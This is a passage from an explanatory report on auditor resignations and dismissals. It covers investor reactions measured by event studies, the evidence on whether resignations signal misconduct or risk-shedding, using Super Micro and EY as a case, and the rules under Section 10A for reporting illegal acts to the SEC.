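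These points are weaker than they look. BDO had a finished investigation to work from, which EY did not. EY had seen the interim findings three weeks before it resigned, so it knew where the review was heading. The investigation was also only partly independent, because the board whose independence EY doubted had chosen the committee's only member, and the company wrote the public summary of her findings.

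EY said that it could not rely on what Super Micro told it. It never claimed that the accounts were false, so the lack of a restatement does not refute EY's statement, although investors who read the letter as a hint of false accounts have so far been wrong. The committee's own findings partly support EY on the narrower point of whether the company had kept it fully informed. Whether those lapses justified resigning depends on the information that came to EY's attention in the autumn of 2024, which its letter did not describe.

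## How share prices react to auditor resignations and dismissals

Super Micro's shares fell by a third when investors read EY's letter, but one case can't show how investors usually respond when an auditor leaves. Researchers have averaged share price changes across many companies around the day the news came out. Investors seem to respond mostly to specific warnings and to signs that the departure caught the company unprepared. The evidence on resignations without a stated reason is mixed.

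### How an event study works

A share can fall on the day an auditor resigns simply because the whole market fell. An event study tries to remove that part of the change. Researchers take a period before the event and estimate how the share normally moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α (the intercept) is its usual return on days when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

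Suppose a share has a beta of 1.2 and an intercept of zero. On the day the company files its 8-K, the market falls 0.5% and the share falls 6%. The expected return is 1.2 × −0.5% = −0.6%, so the abnormal return is −6% − (−0.6%) = −5.4%.

Investors may learn the news slightly before the filing or react slowly to it, so researchers often add up each company's abnormal returns over several days, then average the totals across the sample. Holowczak, Louton and colleagues (2019) used a fairly typical design in *Modeling Market Reactions to Auditor Changes Using Variable Selection Algorithms*. They estimated each share's normal behavior over 180 days, left a 16-day gap before the event, and measured abnormal returns from three days before the filing to three days after.

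Averaging across companies cancels much of the effect of unrelated news, but small samples remain noisy. Suppose a small company's abnormal return typically varies by 4 percentage points a day, or about 7 points over three days. With 25 such companies, the average would have to fall by about 2.7% before researchers could be reasonably confident that the fall wasn't due to chance. With 100 companies, about 1.4% would be enough.

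### Resignations with and without a stated reason

Wells and Loudder studied 86 auditor resignations from 1988 to 1991. They report in a summary in the American Accounting Association's *Contents of Auditing* (1997) that share prices fell when the 8-K came out, which suggests that investors were surprised by the resignations and took them as bad news. Most of the companies had not disclosed why the auditor resigned. Wells and Loudder thought investors might infer the reason from the profession's standards, which list grounds for resigning.

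The average fall would also have been 2% if shares in a quarter of the companies had dropped 8% and the rest had not moved, so it may not mean that an unexplained resignation is generally bad news.

Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues (2005), in *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms' financial reporting?*, examined 109 auditor resignations from 1994 to 1998. In about a quarter of them, the company disclosed a disagreement over its accounting or the adequacy of its internal controls, and its shares had negative abnormal returns. In the other three-quarters, which the researchers called "unexplained", they found no effect on the former client's shares. They concluded that a resignation is not informative by itself, and that most unexplained resignations probably came from audit firms' periodic reviews of their riskier clients.

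The pattern resembles the invented example in the first section, where an unexplained resignation was much weaker evidence of misconduct than an explained one.

However, the unexplained group contained only about 82 resignations. If their returns were as noisy as those in the example above, researchers would fail to detect an average fall of 1.5% about half the time. Beneish and colleagues' result is good evidence against a large reaction to unexplained resignations, but weaker evidence against a small one.

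Resignations may also have become less informative between the two studies. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) cites press reports from 1993 and 1997 about the largest audit firms dropping risky clients. If auditors were routinely dropping clients by the mid-1990s, investors had less reason to see each resignation as a sign of trouble.

British evidence suggests that an auditor's resignation can inform investors even when the auditor reports no problem. An auditor who resigns in the United Kingdom must warn shareholders and creditors of anything they ought to know. Dunn, Hillier and Marshall (1999), in *The market reaction to auditor resignations*, found that very few auditors mentioned a problem, but share prices still reacted negatively on the date of the resignation letter. The strength of the reaction was related to the size of the audit firm.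 They argue that investors have reason to take a resignation seriously because resigning is costly for an auditor, especially when the client is a listed company.

British investors may also have given little weight to auditors' assurances that nothing was wrong. Dunn and Stewart's *Resignation or Abdication* (1999) looked at 340 British resignations and found that almost all the auditors had stated there was nothing to report. If auditors with serious concerns sign the same statement as everyone else, investors can't rely on it.

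### Which warnings matter most to investors

*Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events* (Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan, 2003) examined 1,264 auditor changes from 1993 to 1996, covering both dismissals and resignations. Of the companies involved, 118 disclosed reportable events, and their average abnormal return was −2.75% over three days and −5.53% over seven. The result held after controlling for resignations and disagreements, so investors were apparently responding to the reportable events themselves.

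Investors reacted more strongly when the auditor doubted management's word or the reliability of the accounts than when it found weak internal controls. This makes sense because a company can have poor controls and still produce correct figures. EY's warning about Super Micro was the more serious kind.

Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, found that share prices reacted negatively to reportable events in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They suggest that investors had stopped treating every resignation as bad news and had begun responding to the specific reasons for it. The change may have been more gradual, since Whisenant and colleagues found that investors were already reacting to reportable events in the mid-1990s.

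The stated reason for an auditor change can also affect how much investors trust the company's later figures. When investors trust a company's accounts less, an unexpectedly good or bad profit figure should move its share price less. *Market Response to Earnings Surprises Conditional on Reasons for an Auditor Change* tested this on 802 auditor changes from 1991 to 1997. Prices responded less to these surprises after companies changed auditors over disagreements or fees, and more after they changed to get better service.

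Share prices react more negatively to auditor resignations at some companies than at others. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* reports that Griffin and Lont (2010) found an especially large negative reaction when the company had earlier securities lawsuits or a high risk of bankruptcy. *Auditor Resignation and Firm Ownership Structure*, which covers US auditor resignations from 2004 to 2008, found that returns were less negative for family firms than for other firms.

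Average price reactions are a poor guide to how any single company's shares will react. Holowczak and colleagues applied several earlier models to 1,133 auditor changes from 2001 to 2018, excluding former clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed in 2002. The models explained at most 1% of the differences in abnormal returns between companies. Share prices did no worse after resignations than after other auditor changes, once the models controlled for factors such as disagreements and reportable events. A statistical procedure for choosing variables left resignation out, and the resulting model explained only about 5% of the differences.

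### Good news for the clients an auditor keeps

Beneish and colleagues also looked at companies that the resigning auditor had kept as clients. They matched them by industry to the company that had lost its auditor, and found that the poorly performing ones had positive abnormal returns when the media reported an unexplained resignation. This question was already the subject of an earlier version of the work, Beneish, Hopkins and Jansen (2001), *Do Auditor Resignations Convey Private Information About Continuing Audit Clients?*

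Their explanation is that audit firms review their weak clients at about the same time. If an auditor drops one struggling retailer and keeps another, investors can infer that the second probably passed a review whose results they can't see.

Suppose investors think that 20% of an auditor's struggling clients have unreliable accounts. The auditor reviews them all, and drops 40% of those with unreliable accounts but only 5% of the rest. For a client that the auditor keeps, the probability of unreliable accounts falls to

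(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 14%.

If the auditor drops a client, the probability rises to 67%. Averaged across all clients, the two probabilities must still equal the original 20%, because the review sorts the clients without changing their accounts.

If an auditor's review of its clients is good news for those it keeps, it should be bad news for those it drops. Beneish and colleagues found that share prices rose for the continuing clients, but they did not find a fall for the dropped ones. Investors may already have marked down the dropped companies and so learned little from the resignation. The fall may also have been too small to detect in a sample of this size. Or the continuing clients' gains could be partly chance, since they appeared only among poor performers and around resignations that the media reported.

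If the effect is real, investors can still learn something from an auditor's departure when no reason is given, but mostly about companies other than the one the auditor left.

### When no replacement is ready

The end of one auditor's engagement and the hiring of the next are separate events under the 8-K rules. A company that already has a replacement can report both in one filing. Otherwise it must file twice.

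*Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* reproduces two auditor-change disclosures. In July 2016, American Electric Power reported in one filing that it had held a competitive bidding process and chosen PricewaterhouseCoopers to replace Deloitte. In June 2015, a smaller company, Abakan, reported that its auditor, Skoda Minotti, had resigned, and it did not hire a new firm until a month later. Abakan reported no disagreements or reportable events. Apart from an earlier going-concern warning, the lack of an immediate replacement was the main sign that this departure might differ from American Electric Power's.

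The paper also reports that Lynch's 2008 dissertation found no significant abnormal return when companies named the old and new auditors in the same filing. When a company's first filing did not name a new auditor, the abnormal returns on the day of that filing were as follows.

| How the company described the change | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| The auditor resigned | −2.86% |
| The auditor declined to stand for reappointment | −2.04% |
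| The company dismissed the auditor | −1.06% |
| All first filings without a new auditor | −2.28% |

Part of the fall may reflect the practical risks of having no auditor, as it may have at Super Micro. But prices recovered only slightly when the company announced a replacement. If investors had worried only about the vacancy, filling it should have reversed most of the fall.

The labels "resignation" and "dismissal" are not always reliable. A company that expects its auditor to resign can dismiss the auditor first. An auditor resigning on friendly terms can also give long notice so that the company has time to find a successor. The lack of a replacement is harder to disguise, although a company could delay the formal break until it has hired a new auditor.

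The 2018 paper tests this signal on 3,186 auditor changes between 2000 and 2016. Companies described 724 of them as resignations, and in 944 the old auditor left and the new one arrived on different dates. Companies whose auditor change met both conditions had the clearest signs of manipulated earnings and bankruptcy risk, according to formulas that estimate each from published accounts.

This finding is tentative for two reasons. The formula for manipulation flagged more than half of the companies in the sample, so it can't have identified only those that were cheating. The test also treats different dates as evidence of two filings, but a company that hires a new auditor a day or two after losing the old one can report both in a single 8-K.

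The time of year when an auditor leaves can also be a warning. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* (Her, Howard and Son, 2019) studied auditor changes from 2003 to 2014. It classed a change as "planned" if it came after the year's audit report but before the shareholders' meeting, and "abrupt" otherwise. Abrupt changes were more likely to be resignations. Companies with abrupt changes were more likely to have weak controls and to lose their stock exchange listing within a year, and investors saw them as riskier.

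### Why a change of auditor can be good news

Dismissals are especially hard to interpret. The University of Notre Dame's *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* points out that a company may dismiss its auditor because it wants a better one, or because it wants to avoid correcting errors the auditor is finding in its accounts.

*Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches* (Teoh, 1992) analyzes how investors should respond when a bad audit opinion may lead a company to dismiss its auditor. The price reaction depends on the opinion the company received before the change. A switch can be good for investors but can also lower the share price, even if changing auditors costs nothing and the company and its auditor are not colluding.

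When a company switches auditors after a qualified opinion, the switch can be a sign that the company is sound. Suppose that a group of companies has just received qualified opinions, and that half of them are sound companies whose auditors were too strict. Sound companies expect a new auditor to recognize this, so 40% of them switch. Only 20% of the unsound companies switch, since most expect a new auditor to agree with the old one. Investors who see a switch should then raise the probability that the company is sound from 50% to 67%.

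Now suppose that another group of companies has received clean opinions, and that 10% of them have hidden problems. Only 5% of the sound companies switch auditors, since they have little to gain, but 20% of the troubled ones do because they fear what their current auditor will find next year. A switch then raises the probability that a company has hidden problems from 10% to 31%.

*Market Reaction to Deteriorating Auditor-Client Relationships*, a conference paper that builds on Teoh's model, found some support for the idea that changing auditors can be good news. Investors reacted positively when a company with an earlier qualified opinion or misstatement ended the relationship promptly, but not when it waited more than about three quarters. They reacted badly when an auditor left late in the audit cycle, particularly between the end of the financial year and the annual report deadline, perhaps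 because the next auditor would have to rush.

Holowczak and colleagues found somewhat better returns when a company moved to a larger class of audit firm, although the result was only borderline significant. Changing auditors to save money is not necessarily a bad sign. In *Firm Performance Following Auditor Changes For Audit Fee Savings*, Chan, Farrell and colleagues (2011) studied companies that did so and had no other apparent problem. They found mild evidence of positive share returns afterward, mainly for changes made before 2003.

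The average share price reaction to auditor resignations and dismissals can be close to zero even if investors react strongly to many of them, because price rises on good news offset falls on bad news.

### Small companies, other news and leaks

Event studies work best for shares that trade often, but many companies that lose their auditors are small, and small companies' shares often trade infrequently. Suppose dealers will buy a share at $0.95 and sell it at $1.05. If the last trade before the filing was a purchase at $1.05 and the next is a sale at $0.95, the recorded return is −9.5%, although nobody has changed their view of the company. If the share doesn't trade for several days, a short event window may miss the reaction.

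Leaving such companies out creates a different problem. Holowczak and colleagues began with 6,942 auditor changes but had complete data for only about one in six. Companies with incomplete data may well be smaller and weaker, and an auditor's resignation could matter more to them.

An auditor's resignation also tends to coincide with other bad news. A company may announce a loss, a late annual report or a correction to earlier accounts (a restatement) in the same week that its auditor resigns. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* estimates that a restatement greatly raises the odds of a resignation. In an event study, researchers will attribute the whole fall in the share price to the resignation unless they exclude such cases or adjust for the other news.

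Investors may also have expected the resignation. Choi and colleagues found that share prices began to fall 60 days before auditors' resignations became public, and kept falling for at least 30 days afterward. A study that covers only the days around the announcement would miss much of this decline.

Suppose a company will be worth $100 a share if its auditor stays and $90 if it resigns. If investors think there is a 40% chance of a resignation, the price is already $96. When the auditor resigns, the price falls by only about 6%, because it already reflected part of the 10% loss. Super Micro's investors had a similar warning before its auditor resigned, because the company's annual report was late.

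But trouble at a company may cause both a long decline in its share price and its auditor's resignation, so the decline does not prove that anyone leaked the news. *Auditor Changes and Stock Price Crashes*, a doctoral dissertation, found that the four largest audit firms tend to resign from clients whose shares are at high risk of crashing. When the decline and the resignation have the same cause, a study that uses a wider window will attribute to the resignation losses that would have happened anyway.

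### From a price fall to a probability of misconduct

A share price reflects how likely investors think misconduct is and how much it would cost them. Suppose misconduct would reduce a company's value by 40%, and nothing else about the resignation matters. With the probabilities from the first section, a resignation that raises the chance of misconduct from 2% to 17% should lower the price by about 6%. An unexplained resignation, which raises the chance to 7%, should lower the price by about 2%, and an explained one, which raises it to 67%, by about 26%.

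On these assumptions, the 2.75% fall that Whisenant and colleagues found after reportable events would mean that investors raised their estimate of the probability of misconduct by about seven percentage points. If misconduct would cost only 20% of a company's value, the increase would be about 14 points. Both cases would produce the same price fall, which could also come entirely from costs that an innocent company would face, such as higher audit fees or lawsuits by disappointed shareholders.

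Investors can also be wrong about the probability. Several studies, including one by Shu (2000), have found that share prices fall after auditors resign, but even a large and consistent fall would show only that investors had become more worried. To learn whether the companies had done something wrong, researchers have to follow them after the auditor leaves.

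## Misconduct or risk-shedding: what lies behind auditor resignations

Researchers who followed American companies after their auditors resigned found that the companies were unusually likely to face lawsuits, have weak controls and lose their stock exchange listings. One explanation is that the auditors had found or suspected misconduct. Another is risk-shedding, in which an auditor drops a client to reduce its own risk of lawsuits or losses, whether or not the client did anything wrong. Weak companies often run into trouble without misconduct, so the later problems don't show which explanation is right.

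Some resignations have more to do with the audit firm's business strategy than with risk. For instance, a large firm may decide to focus on multinational clients and drop a small manufacturer it has audited without difficulty for years.

### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what outsiders should expect to see in each case.

| | The auditor suspected misconduct | The client was too risky | The client no longer suited the audit firm |
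|---|---|---|---|
| Later restatements | More, including some for fraud | Somewhat more, since weak companies often have weak controls | No more than at similar companies |
| Later lawsuits | More, over conduct before the resignation | More, since shareholders often sue after a share price collapses | No more than at similar companies |
| Audit fees before the resignation | High, because the auditor did extra work | High, because the auditor charged for the risk | Normal, or too low to be worth the auditor's time |
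| Next auditor | A smaller firm, after larger ones refuse the client | A smaller firm, with less to lose in a lawsuit | A firm with similar clients, often a smaller one |

An auditor may resign because it suspects misconduct or because the client is too risky. Both explanations lead to nearly the same predictions, so high fees, lawsuits and a smaller successor firm can't distinguish them. Proof that a fraud began before the auditor left would be better evidence of suspected misconduct, but the auditor may still have known nothing about it and left because the client was short of cash.

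Both explanations can also apply to the same resignation. An auditor that sees a 10% chance of fraud suspects misconduct, and may resign to avoid the risk without finding out whether fraud occurred.

### Why an auditor might not just charge more

An auditor can do extra work on a risky client and raise its fee to cover the likely cost of lawsuits, so the reason it would ever need to resign is not obvious. In *A theory of auditor resignation*, Bockus and Gigler (1998) analyzed this question in terms of auditor liability and audit risk, which is the chance that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts.

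The following example is much simpler than their formal model and isn't taken from it, but it shows how liability can leave an auditor with no workable fee. All the figures are invented.

1. An auditor has 100 clients with the same warning signs. Ten are dishonest, but it can't tell which. Each audit costs $400,000, and each dishonest client will eventually cost the auditor $5 million in damages.
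2. Spread across all 100 clients, the damages come to $500,000 each. The auditor must charge $900,000 to break even.
3. Half of the 90 honest clients refuse to pay that much and go to another firm. The dishonest clients stay, because a respected auditor's signature is worth more to them.
4. Ten of the 55 remaining clients are now dishonest, so the break-even fee rises to about $1.3 million.
5. The other honest clients leave as well. The auditor would now have to charge each dishonest client $5.4 million, which none of them will pay.

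An auditor that foresees this will resign from all 100 clients at the start. It resigns from each because of possible fraud, yet 90 of them are honest. If the auditor could identify the dishonest clients, it would drop only those ten, and a resignation would be proof of misconduct. A resignation is therefore stronger evidence of misconduct when the auditor is better able to tell which clients are dishonest.

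A small audit firm may be able to take on these clients. If it has so little money that a dishonest client can cost it at most $500,000, it can break even by charging $450,000 per audit. This is one reason to expect risky companies to end up with smaller auditors.

Actual fees fit this account fairly well. Griffin and Lont (2011), in *Audit fees around dismissals and resignations*, found that fees were unusually high both before an auditor resigned and under its successor. They think the first auditor charges more for the extra work or risk until the higher fee is no longer enough. Fees were lower than normal both before and after dismissals, which suggests that auditors were cutting prices to keep or win the client.

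The high fees make it less likely that most resigning auditors were simply dropping unprofitable clients. But an auditor would charge more both for investigating suspicious invoices and for accepting the risk of a lawsuit, so the fees don't show which it was doing.

### Lawsuits and unsuitable clients

The best-known studies of why auditors resign date from a period when lawsuits against auditors had become much more common. Krishnan and Krishnan (1997), in *Litigation Risk and Auditor Resignations*, compared companies whose auditors had resigned with two groups of companies that had dismissed theirs, one matched by industry and year and the other by year alone. The second group let them test whether auditors were avoiding whole industries that attract lawsuits, which they could not have seen by comparing companies only within the same industry.

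Krishnan and Krishnan found that companies whose auditors resigned differed from those that dismissed their auditors in ways that affect the chance of a lawsuit. The differences included financial distress, share-price volatility, the auditor's tenure and whether the auditor had issued a modified opinion, especially one with a going-concern warning. Krishnan and Krishnan also used an earlier statistical model to estimate each company's litigation risk, and found that auditors were more likely to have resigned than been dismissed as the estimated risk rose.

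This is good evidence that the risk of lawsuits affects resignations, but it doesn't show that the clients were innocent. Misconduct is a common reason for shareholders to sue, so a company's risk of litigation partly reflects its risk of misconduct. The comparison group was also made up of companies that had dismissed their auditors, some of which may have been hiding misconduct too.

Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, tested whether auditors resign because of the risk of lawsuits or because the client no longer matches the kind of company they usually serve. Both helped explain resignations. A mismatch can arise because the client changes, for example by shrinking, or because the audit firm does, and Shu's evidence pointed to changes at the audit firms. If an auditor resigns because it has raised its minimum client size, investors learn very little about the client.

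Companies' share prices fell after their auditors resigned. Shu found that the size of the fall varied with the risk of litigation, which suggests that investors distinguished between resignations to some extent. Companies that had lost their auditor were more likely to hire a small firm if their legal exposure had grown, but also if they were a poor match for a large auditor, so hiring a small firm could indicate either.

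An auditor can also resign because a client is too important to it. *Client Influence and Auditor Independence Revisited* found that, among risky clients, auditors were on average more likely to resign from those with more influence over the local audit office, even though these clients bring in more revenue. The pattern held among smaller offices and firms outside the largest few. The Translational Research Center's *Auditors More Likely to Resign from Influential Clients* suggests that smaller offices are less able to use safeguards such as peer review. Such an office may resign because it doubts it could stand up to the client, even if it has found no misconduct.

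### What happened to the companies afterward

An auditor knows things about a client that don't appear in its published accounts, and some of this information becomes public later. Ghosh and Tang (2015), in *Auditor resignation and risk factors*, therefore looked at companies before and after their auditors resigned. In the three years after the resignation, the companies were more likely to face class-action lawsuits, have internal control problems and be delisted from a national stock exchange.

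Ghosh and Tang took these outcomes as signs of three risks: that the auditor would be sued, that it would give the wrong opinion, and that the client would fail or become unprofitable. They concluded that auditors consider all three. Only the lawsuits come close to evidence of misconduct, and a lawsuit is only an accusation. Many companies lose their listings simply because their business is failing.

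*Auditor Turnover and the Likelihood of Future Accounting Litigation* also found an association between resignations and later lawsuits, specifically those over accounting. This makes it more plausible that resignations are linked to misstated accounts, although an honest mistake can also lead to an accounting lawsuit.

The clearest link between auditor resignations and fraud comes from research on restatements, but there the restatement came before the resignation. In *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations*, Huang and Scholz found that resignations increased mainly after restatements that involved fraud, turned a profit into a loss, or were announced by the company in a press release. After the more severe restatements, companies whose auditors resigned were also more likely to hire smaller auditors.

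These auditors had good reason to stop trusting their clients. They also had reason to fear a lawsuit, because they had often approved the figures that turned out to be wrong. Whichever reason led them to resign, outsiders already knew about the misstatement. Such resignations add to the count linked to misconduct, but they give investors no advance warning.

The choice of the next auditor may reveal more. *An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations* (Catanach, Irving and colleagues, 2011) found that the largest audit firms were more selective than smaller ones about taking on companies whose previous auditor had resigned. The large firms considered when in the year the auditor had resigned and whether they themselves had the right expertise. Companies that hired smaller firms later had weaker finances and more adverse outcomes, and survived for less time.

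A large firm's acceptance is mildly reassuring, because the firm has examined the client and chosen to risk its own money and reputation. But the smaller firms didn't necessarily do worse audits, since they may have been the only ones willing to take the weakest companies. Super Micro did not restate its financial statements under BDO, which is outside the four largest firms.

### Resignations that companies call dismissals

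All of this research depends on knowing which auditors resigned, but companies supply that label and can dismiss an auditor that is about to resign. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* covers auditor changes from 2000 to 2016, and companies described only 23% of them as resignations.

Scholz (2003), in *Auditor Resignations, Litigation Risk and Litigation Experience*, studied the computer industry from 1988 to 1995. She found that resignations and dismissals looked similar, and suggested that some dismissals were "implicit resignations". If so, comparing reported resignations with reported dismissals will understate how different real resignations are, because some of them are recorded as dismissals.

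After a scandal, either the auditor or the client may end the relationship, so whether the departure is called a resignation or a dismissal may depend on who acted first. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2013), in *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements*, found that companies were more likely to dismiss their auditors after severe restatements, mostly when the auditor was outside the Big Four.

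Burks and Stevens tested whether investors could learn more from what a company disclosed about dismissing its auditor or from when the dismissal happened. Their published study covered about 1,400 dismissals, according to the University of Notre Dame. Timing helped to forecast whether the company would later restate its accounts, but disclosures of disagreements or other auditor concerns did not. A dismissal in the third or fourth quarter of the fiscal year, or during the audit work after year-end, raised the chance of a restatement by roughly 40%.

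Companies usually choose their auditor early in the year, so a company that dismisses its auditor in the autumn has changed its mind within months. A dispute over the accounts is an obvious possible reason. Item 304 requires companies to disclose such disputes, yet they were no more likely to disclose one after a late dismissal than after an early one. This is a serious criticism of the rule.

An earlier version of the study, covering 3,976 dismissals in fiscal years 2001 to 2012, gave larger estimates. CFO reported its finding that dismissals after the second quarter roughly doubled the odds of a restatement over the next two years and more than quadrupled the odds of a material weakness. The restatement risk after these late dismissals was close to the risk after a resignation. If 10% of companies restate after an early dismissal, doubling the odds would raise the figure to about 18%, while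 the published version's 40% increase, which is the safer estimate to use, would raise it to 14%.

Late dismissals might also lead to errors because the new auditor has to rush. *Does the Timing of Auditor Changes Affect Audit Quality?* found more misstatements at companies that hired a new auditor during or after the fourth quarter, but no decline in audit quality at those that hired one earlier. Burks and Stevens rejected rushing as the explanation. According to the abstract that Marsh reproduces in *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*, their analysis pointed to growing, undisclosed conflicts with the old auditor.

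Third-quarter dismissals only partly separate conflict from haste as explanations for the extra restatements. An auditor hired in the third quarter has several months to prepare, so haste is a poor explanation for the extra restatements after these dismissals. It could still explain some of them, because a company may take weeks to find a replacement. After dismissals in the fourth quarter or later, both conflict and haste are plausible explanations.

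Companies will sometimes explain a dismissal if a regulator asks. In 2010 the SEC asked Blue Wave Group why it had dismissed its auditor. The company replied that the auditor had misled it about the auditor's expertise and that its main contact there was "still in school". Burks suggested that the SEC include such questions in its regular reviews of company filings, where companies' answers already become public.

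### How many resignations involve misconduct?

A Swedish study has enough data to estimate a share, though only for very small companies that went bankrupt. *Does Mandatory Auditing Reduce Fraud?* (Alexeyeva, Frii and colleagues, 2026) combined company data with records of suspected and convicted offenders. Its main sample contained 6,271 companies, with accounts from 2011 to 2016. The auditor had left 551 of them within two years before the bankruptcy.

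In the two years after bankruptcy, the authorities suspected a director or chief executive of accounting fraud at 38.3% of the companies whose auditor had left, compared with 22.5% of the others. The gap was still 14 to 16 percentage points after Alexeyeva and colleagues adjusted for differences such as debt and company size. Convictions followed a similar pattern.

Auditors left about 14% of the companies later suspected of fraud and 7% of the others, so a departure was about twice as likely at a suspected company. The signal was weaker than in the invented example in the first section, where a departure was ten times as likely.

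Some of the Swedish auditors probably knew things about their clients that the published accounts didn't show. The gap was about 20 percentage points in smaller towns but only about half that in the three largest city areas. The researchers suggest this is because small-town auditors know their clients better, which would not have helped an auditor who was reacting only to weak published accounts.

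Auditor departures in Sweden became a stronger signal of misconduct when they became less common. Until the end of 2010, every Swedish company had to have an audit, and auditors left 21% of failing small companies in the two years before bankruptcy. After audits became voluntary for small companies, the figure fell to 9%, and departures became more closely associated with accounting fraud. One possible reason is that more auditors left over matters such as unpaid fees under the old rule.

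The 38.3% should be interpreted cautiously, however. In Sweden, accounting fraud includes neglecting the books and does not require intent. An auditor may leave simply because there are no proper books to audit. The data also include cases in which the company ended the engagement. More than half of the companies in the sample had no audit report with their accounts two years before bankruptcy.

The American studies don't support a similar estimate. They show that resignations are associated with lawsuit risk, restatements and business failure, but none of these is a count of misconduct. Researchers can't count undiscovered frauds, and some resignations are reported as dismissals. The closest American figure is for dismissals, not resignations. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals from 1996 to 1998.

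More recent figures set a rough limit on how often a major restatement follows. According to the PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025), about 3% of companies a year announced a major restatement between 2005 and 2024. Just under 30% of those companies had changed auditors in the previous year, compared with 11% of companies generally. That means about 8% of companies that changed auditors announced a major restatement within a year, against about 2.4% of the rest. Some of these restatements may have happened because the new auditor found old mistakes.

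The 8% covers resignations and dismissals together. If 23% of auditor changes are resignations, as in the 2000 to 2016 sample, and every restatement followed a resignation, then about 35% of resignations would be followed by a major restatement within a year. The true figure must be lower, because Burks and Stevens found that restatements follow dismissals too. Fewer still would involve misconduct, since many restatements correct innocent mistakes. But the 35% limit doesn't cover misconduct that came to light after the first year or never led to a restatement.

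## Section 10A: when an auditor must report illegal acts

Under Item 304, investors rely on the company to disclose its auditor's warnings. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act can require the auditor to report a client's illegal acts directly to the SEC. Congress added the section through the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, and it first applied to fiscal years beginning in 1996. The reports are confidential, and the SEC receives only a few each year.

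### From discovery to the SEC

Section 10A, as set out in the U.S. Code, defines an illegal act as anything that violates a law or a rule with the force of law. If an auditor comes across information during an audit indicating that an illegal act has occurred or may have occurred, the auditor must determine whether one is likely to have occurred. This applies even if the act seems too small to affect the accounts. If an illegal act is likely, the auditor must consider its possible effect on the financial statements, including any fines and damages. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must also tell the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee is adequately informed.

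The auditor has to go further only if it then reaches three conclusions:

1. The violation materially affects the company's accounts.
2. Senior managers have not put it right promptly and adequately, and the board has not made them do so.
3. This failure is reasonably expected to justify a departure from the standard audit report, or the auditor's resignation.

If all three hold, the auditor must report its conclusions directly to the board of directors as soon as practicable. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it must either resign or send the SEC its own report within one more business day.

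The auditor may resign or keep the client at this stage, but either way it must send the report by the same deadline if the company has not notified the SEC.

The following example is invented.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, February 3 | The auditor finds invoices for $12 million of sales to a customer that may not exist. | None set |
| Monday, February 9 | It decides that fraud is likely and tells the finance director and the audit committee. | As soon as practicable |
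| Wednesday, March 4 | Management still refuses to correct the accounts and the board has not intervened. The auditor reaches the three conclusions. | None set |
| Thursday, March 5 | The board receives the auditor's report. | As soon as practicable |
| Friday, March 6 | This is the company's last day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy. | One business day |
| Monday, March 9 | If no copy has arrived, this is the auditor's last day to send the SEC its report. | One more business day |

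If the auditor also resigns on March 9, the company's 8-K is due by Friday, March 13, and the auditor's public letter could follow as late as March 27. In that case, the SEC would have the auditor's own account more than two weeks before investors did. The law sets no fixed time for the earlier steps, though, and in this example a month passed before the short deadlines began.

### Protected from lawsuits and hidden from the public

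Section 10A removes part of the legal risk of accusing a client, since an auditor cannot be held liable in a private lawsuit for any finding, conclusion or statement in the report it sends to the SEC. The protection is limited to that report, and the section does not mention the letter a former auditor writes under Item 304. It also would not stop shareholders from suing over a careless audit in an earlier year.

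The SEC can also impose a civil penalty on an auditor that willfully fails to meet its reporting duties at the last stage, and on anyone else who caused the violation.

The public doesn't see the reports. Under Rule 10A-1, which implements the section, they go to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant and have the same exemption from freedom of information requests as the agency's investigative records. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) explains that most SEC filings exist to inform the market, whereas these exist mainly to help the agency enforce the law. The SEC argues that investors still benefit indirectly, because companies and auditors are unlikely to publicly contradict what they have told the agency privately.

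That argument is strongest when the company has to make a public statement on the subject. If the auditor stays on, the company won't file an 8-K about a change of auditor, and investors may not learn that anything is wrong until the audit report comes out.

### How many reports the SEC receives

*Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the use of Section 10A. The SEC had received 29 reports under the section by May 15, 2003, or about four a year. Six of them had arrived by mid-December 1999. The reports concerned matters such as improperly recorded revenue and undisclosed stock option expenses.

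SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every report. By May 2003 the SEC had brought actions against eight of the 29 companies and was still investigating 10. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem to the SEC's satisfaction or had gone out of business.

At least 28% of the reports preceded an SEC action against the company, and the figure could have risen to 62% if all the open investigations had led to one. By comparison, only about 8% of companies that change auditors announce a major restatement within a year. The two outcomes are different, and an SEC action doesn't prove misconduct, but a Section 10A report is a much stronger warning than a change of auditor.

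Later counts are patchy. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for Extension of Rule 10A-1*, from 2008, gives ten notices and reports in 2001, four in 2006 and two in 2007. The 2001 total was the highest for any year up to then. The statement adds that few came from auditors, because an auditor has to report only if the company fails to.

More recent statements put the average at approximately five a year, but this may not be a new count. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2014* (2014) calls it the average over the 15 years the requirement had been in place, but the requirement had applied for almost 19. The 2025 statement gives the same average over 29 years. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) gives only an upper bound of fewer than ten a year.

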